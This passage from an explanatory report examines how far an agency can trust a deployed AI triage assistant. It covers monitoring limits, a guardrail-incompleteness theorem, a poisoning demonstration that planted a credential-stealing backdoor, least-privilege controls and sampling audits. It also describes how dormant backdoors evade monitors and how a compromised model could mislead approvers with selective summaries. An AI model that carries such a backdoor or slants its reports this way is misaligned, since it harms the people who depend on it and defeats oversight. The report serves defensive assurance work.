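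Most alarms of this kind have ordinary causes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial X-ray products at two NHS trusts. Most of the unusual images that the monitor flagged were of poor quality, and the products' outputs were largely stable. The results for images and outputs come from only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers collected the other trust's data too late. An agency with the same rule would lose the evidence of a backdoor that somebody triggered six weeks earlier. However, keeping letters for longer would leave more private information in the logs.

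Many organisations do less than this. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1 per cent of hospitals using machine learning evaluated and monitored it after introduction in 2024. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewees at most institutions described their monitoring methods as improvised. One specialist recalled that about five years earlier his hospital had monitored nothing.

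### How much a quiet monitor proves

Suppose an embedded model has a 1 per cent chance of being tampered with after delivery, and monitoring catches nine in ten of these cases. The model also has a 1 per cent chance of having been compromised before delivery, which monitoring never catches. Assume that there are no false alarms and that no model is compromised both before and after delivery.

Among 10,000 such models, 200 are compromised. The monitor raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 that somebody altered after delivery. That leaves 9,910 models with a quiet monitor, and 110 of them are compromised:

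(10 + 100) ÷ 9,910 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

The absence of alerts lowers the estimated chance of compromise from 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Better monitoring of the same kind adds very little.

| Share of later tampering that monitoring catches | Chance of compromise when the monitor is quiet |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00% |
| 50% | 1.51% |
| 90% | 1.11% |
| 99% | 1.02% |
| All | 1.01% |

Even a perfect monitor would leave the chance at about 1 per cent, because it cannot change what happened before delivery. If the agency instead kept the ordinary monitor and halved the pre-delivery risk, perhaps by choosing a publisher with better control of its training data, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

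The assumption that monitoring never catches a model compromised before delivery is a simplification. A model with a backdoor for downloading scripts would set off a network alarm when it tried to download one. But many monitors learn what is normal by watching the system for its first few weeks, so they would learn to treat misbehaviour during that period as normal. The agency can also compare the assistant's behaviour with the tickets that clerks opened before it was introduced. If such comparisons caught a third of the models compromised before delivery, the chance of compromise when monitoring raised no alarm would be about 0.8 per cent.

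The 90 per cent detection rate has to account for how staff respond to alarms. If monitors raise so many false alarms that staff also dismiss half the true ones, the detection rate falls to 45 per cent and the remaining chance rises to almost 1.6 per cent. The agency can estimate its own rate by staging attacks. The National Academies committee recommended that testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitor detects it. For the triage assistant, staff could put an altered adapter on a test server and see who raises the alarm and how soon.

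A longer period without suspicious activity isn't necessarily stronger evidence that the system is uncompromised. If nobody has sent the trigger for a dormant backdoor, a year of normal logs is no better evidence of its absence than a day of them.

### What NIST's theorem proves

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. NIST said the proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a model from responding to forbidden requests, and Vassilev said no finite set of them can withstand every hostile prompt.

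Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev's final version appeared in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026. The argument uses a later form of Gödel's theorem, about the length of computer programs:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.
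2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n" is true.
3. Write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some x, and then prints x. It needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million, that is only 20 extra bits, so for a large enough n the program is shorter than n.
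4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n would have printed x, which contradicts the statement it had just proved. So no checker can prove the statement for any x, although it is true for infinitely many.

The theorem alone doesn't establish that some hostile prompt gets past every guardrail. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that print a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. The third step also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, which is most of what a perfect guardrail would need to do. And a filter that rejected every letter would be useless, but it would stop every hostile one.

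Vassilev's case for that conclusion relies more on the ambiguity of language. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. This is a good argument, and experiments such as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support it, but it doesn't prove the conclusion.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. A complete list of forbidden prompts for such a model exists in principle, but its size is the obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

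The paper considers attacks through a model's prompts, so it is relevant to the steering claim. It does not analyse altered weights or poisoned training data, though its broad definition of guardrails, which includes data cleaning, monitoring and approval steps, could suggest that it does.

Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. He recommends that testers constantly look for new attacks, that staff update guardrails against each one, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford. Updating a filter does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights. Replacing the model might, but the agency would then have to examine the new model's soundness from scratch, because it too could have been compromised before delivery.

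### Limiting the damage a model can do

The agency may not need to prove that the model is uncompromised if a compromised one could do little harm. Limiting potential harm is ordinary security practice. A bank, for example, limits what each cashier can take from the till rather than establishing that every cashier is honest before it opens.

Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) makes this case for coding agents. It describes an October demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used 125 poisoned examples and less than $50 of computing to train a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter model. On all 50 test prompts containing the trigger, the model generated a request to run a script that collects passwords and keys. Stealing them also required an environment that allowed the command and let the data out.

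For the triage assistant, least privilege might look like this:

| Limit | What enforces it | What a compromised model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| It receives one letter at a time | The mail software | Misjudge that letter |
| It picks from fixed lists of departments and urgency levels | The ticket system, which rejects anything else | Pick the wrong entry |
| It can suggest that a letter is a duplicate but cannot close the case | The ticket system | Delay the letter |
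| The server connects only to the mail and ticket systems | The firewall | Nothing beyond those two systems |

The model picks one of 12 departments, one of three urgency levels, and yes or no for duplicates, so it has 72 possible answers. Staff can go through them and assess how much harm the worst one would do.

These limits also reduce the damage from compromises that monitoring misses. If an unrestricted assistant could do $1 million of damage, a 1.1 per cent chance of compromise means an expected loss of $11,000. If the limits reduce the possible damage to $20,000, the expected loss falls to $220, whether the tampering took place before or after delivery. These figures are invented, but few improvements in detection could reduce the expected loss fiftyfold.

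The limits have to be enforced outside the model. A line in the system prompt that forbids closing cases is only more text for the model to process, so it can't guarantee that the model will comply. If the assistant's account has no permission to close cases, the ticket system will reject any attempt, whatever the model writes. The manager's approved server does help here, because its access controls and firewall enforce the limits. An intruder with administrator privileges could remove those protections, so the ticket system should run on a separate machine under separate accounts.

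Permissions also tend to grow. Caimito Agile Life describes an agent's authority expanding "one reasonable request at a time". If the assistant works well for six months, somebody will propose letting it close obvious duplicates itself and will cite its good record as the reason, even though an assistant with a dormant backdoor would have the same record.

### Human approval and independent checks

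Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as closing a case or sending a decision, but it works less well as a routine check. In the NHS study, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the software stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. The study did not measure the software's accuracy, so it can't rule out that the readers had learned the software was usually right. Either way, a clerk who has approved 999 correct tickets is poorly prepared to notice a false one.

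The screen that shows the clerk the assistant's summary also has to show the original letter, including any text that the software extracted but a person would not normally see. Otherwise, the clerk has nothing to check the summary against.

An independent check avoids some of this. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once radiologists stop reading certain images, the usual audits of where they disagree with the software are lost. It suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the images the software calls normal. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, also uses the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the truth. The agency's clerks could sort a random 2 per cent of letters (40 a day) before seeing the assistant's tickets.

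That sample would soon reveal general sabotage. For the contractor with 20 complaints a month, the chance that it includes even one of them is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

Simple software can do better on this point. The ticket system could accept two letters as duplicates only if they come from the same sender or quote the same case number, and pass the rest to a clerk. The agency could also tell each complainant in writing which earlier letter it has matched with theirs, since people whose complaint has been merged into somebody else's case have a strong reason to object.

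### When the harm is in the advice

These measures all depend on software or a person being able to intervene between the model's output and its consequences. Some mistakes cause harm before that happens. For example, a letter appealing against a benefit decision may have to reach the right office within 14 days, and an assistant that can only choose a department can still make it late by choosing the wrong one.

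The problem is greater when the output is advice. Suppose the agency asks the assistant to summarise a year of complaints for the official who will decide whether to renew the contractor's contract. The assistant needs permission only to read the complaints. If its summary leaves out the serious ones, the official may renew the contract in good faith, using authority the assistant never had. Requiring human approval doesn't prevent this, because the summary misleads the person giving the approval.

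The sepsis system has the same problem. It displays a risk score and gives no treatment, but a falsely low score could delay treatment for a patient who needs it within hours, and the hospital may not have a confirmed diagnosis for days. Having a doctor examine every patient regardless of the score provides a real check, but it uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

The official can have a clerk pick 30 of the year's 240 complaints at random and read them in full. If the summary omits 24 serious ones, a tenth of the total, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it omits only the two that matter most, the chance is about 23 per cent.
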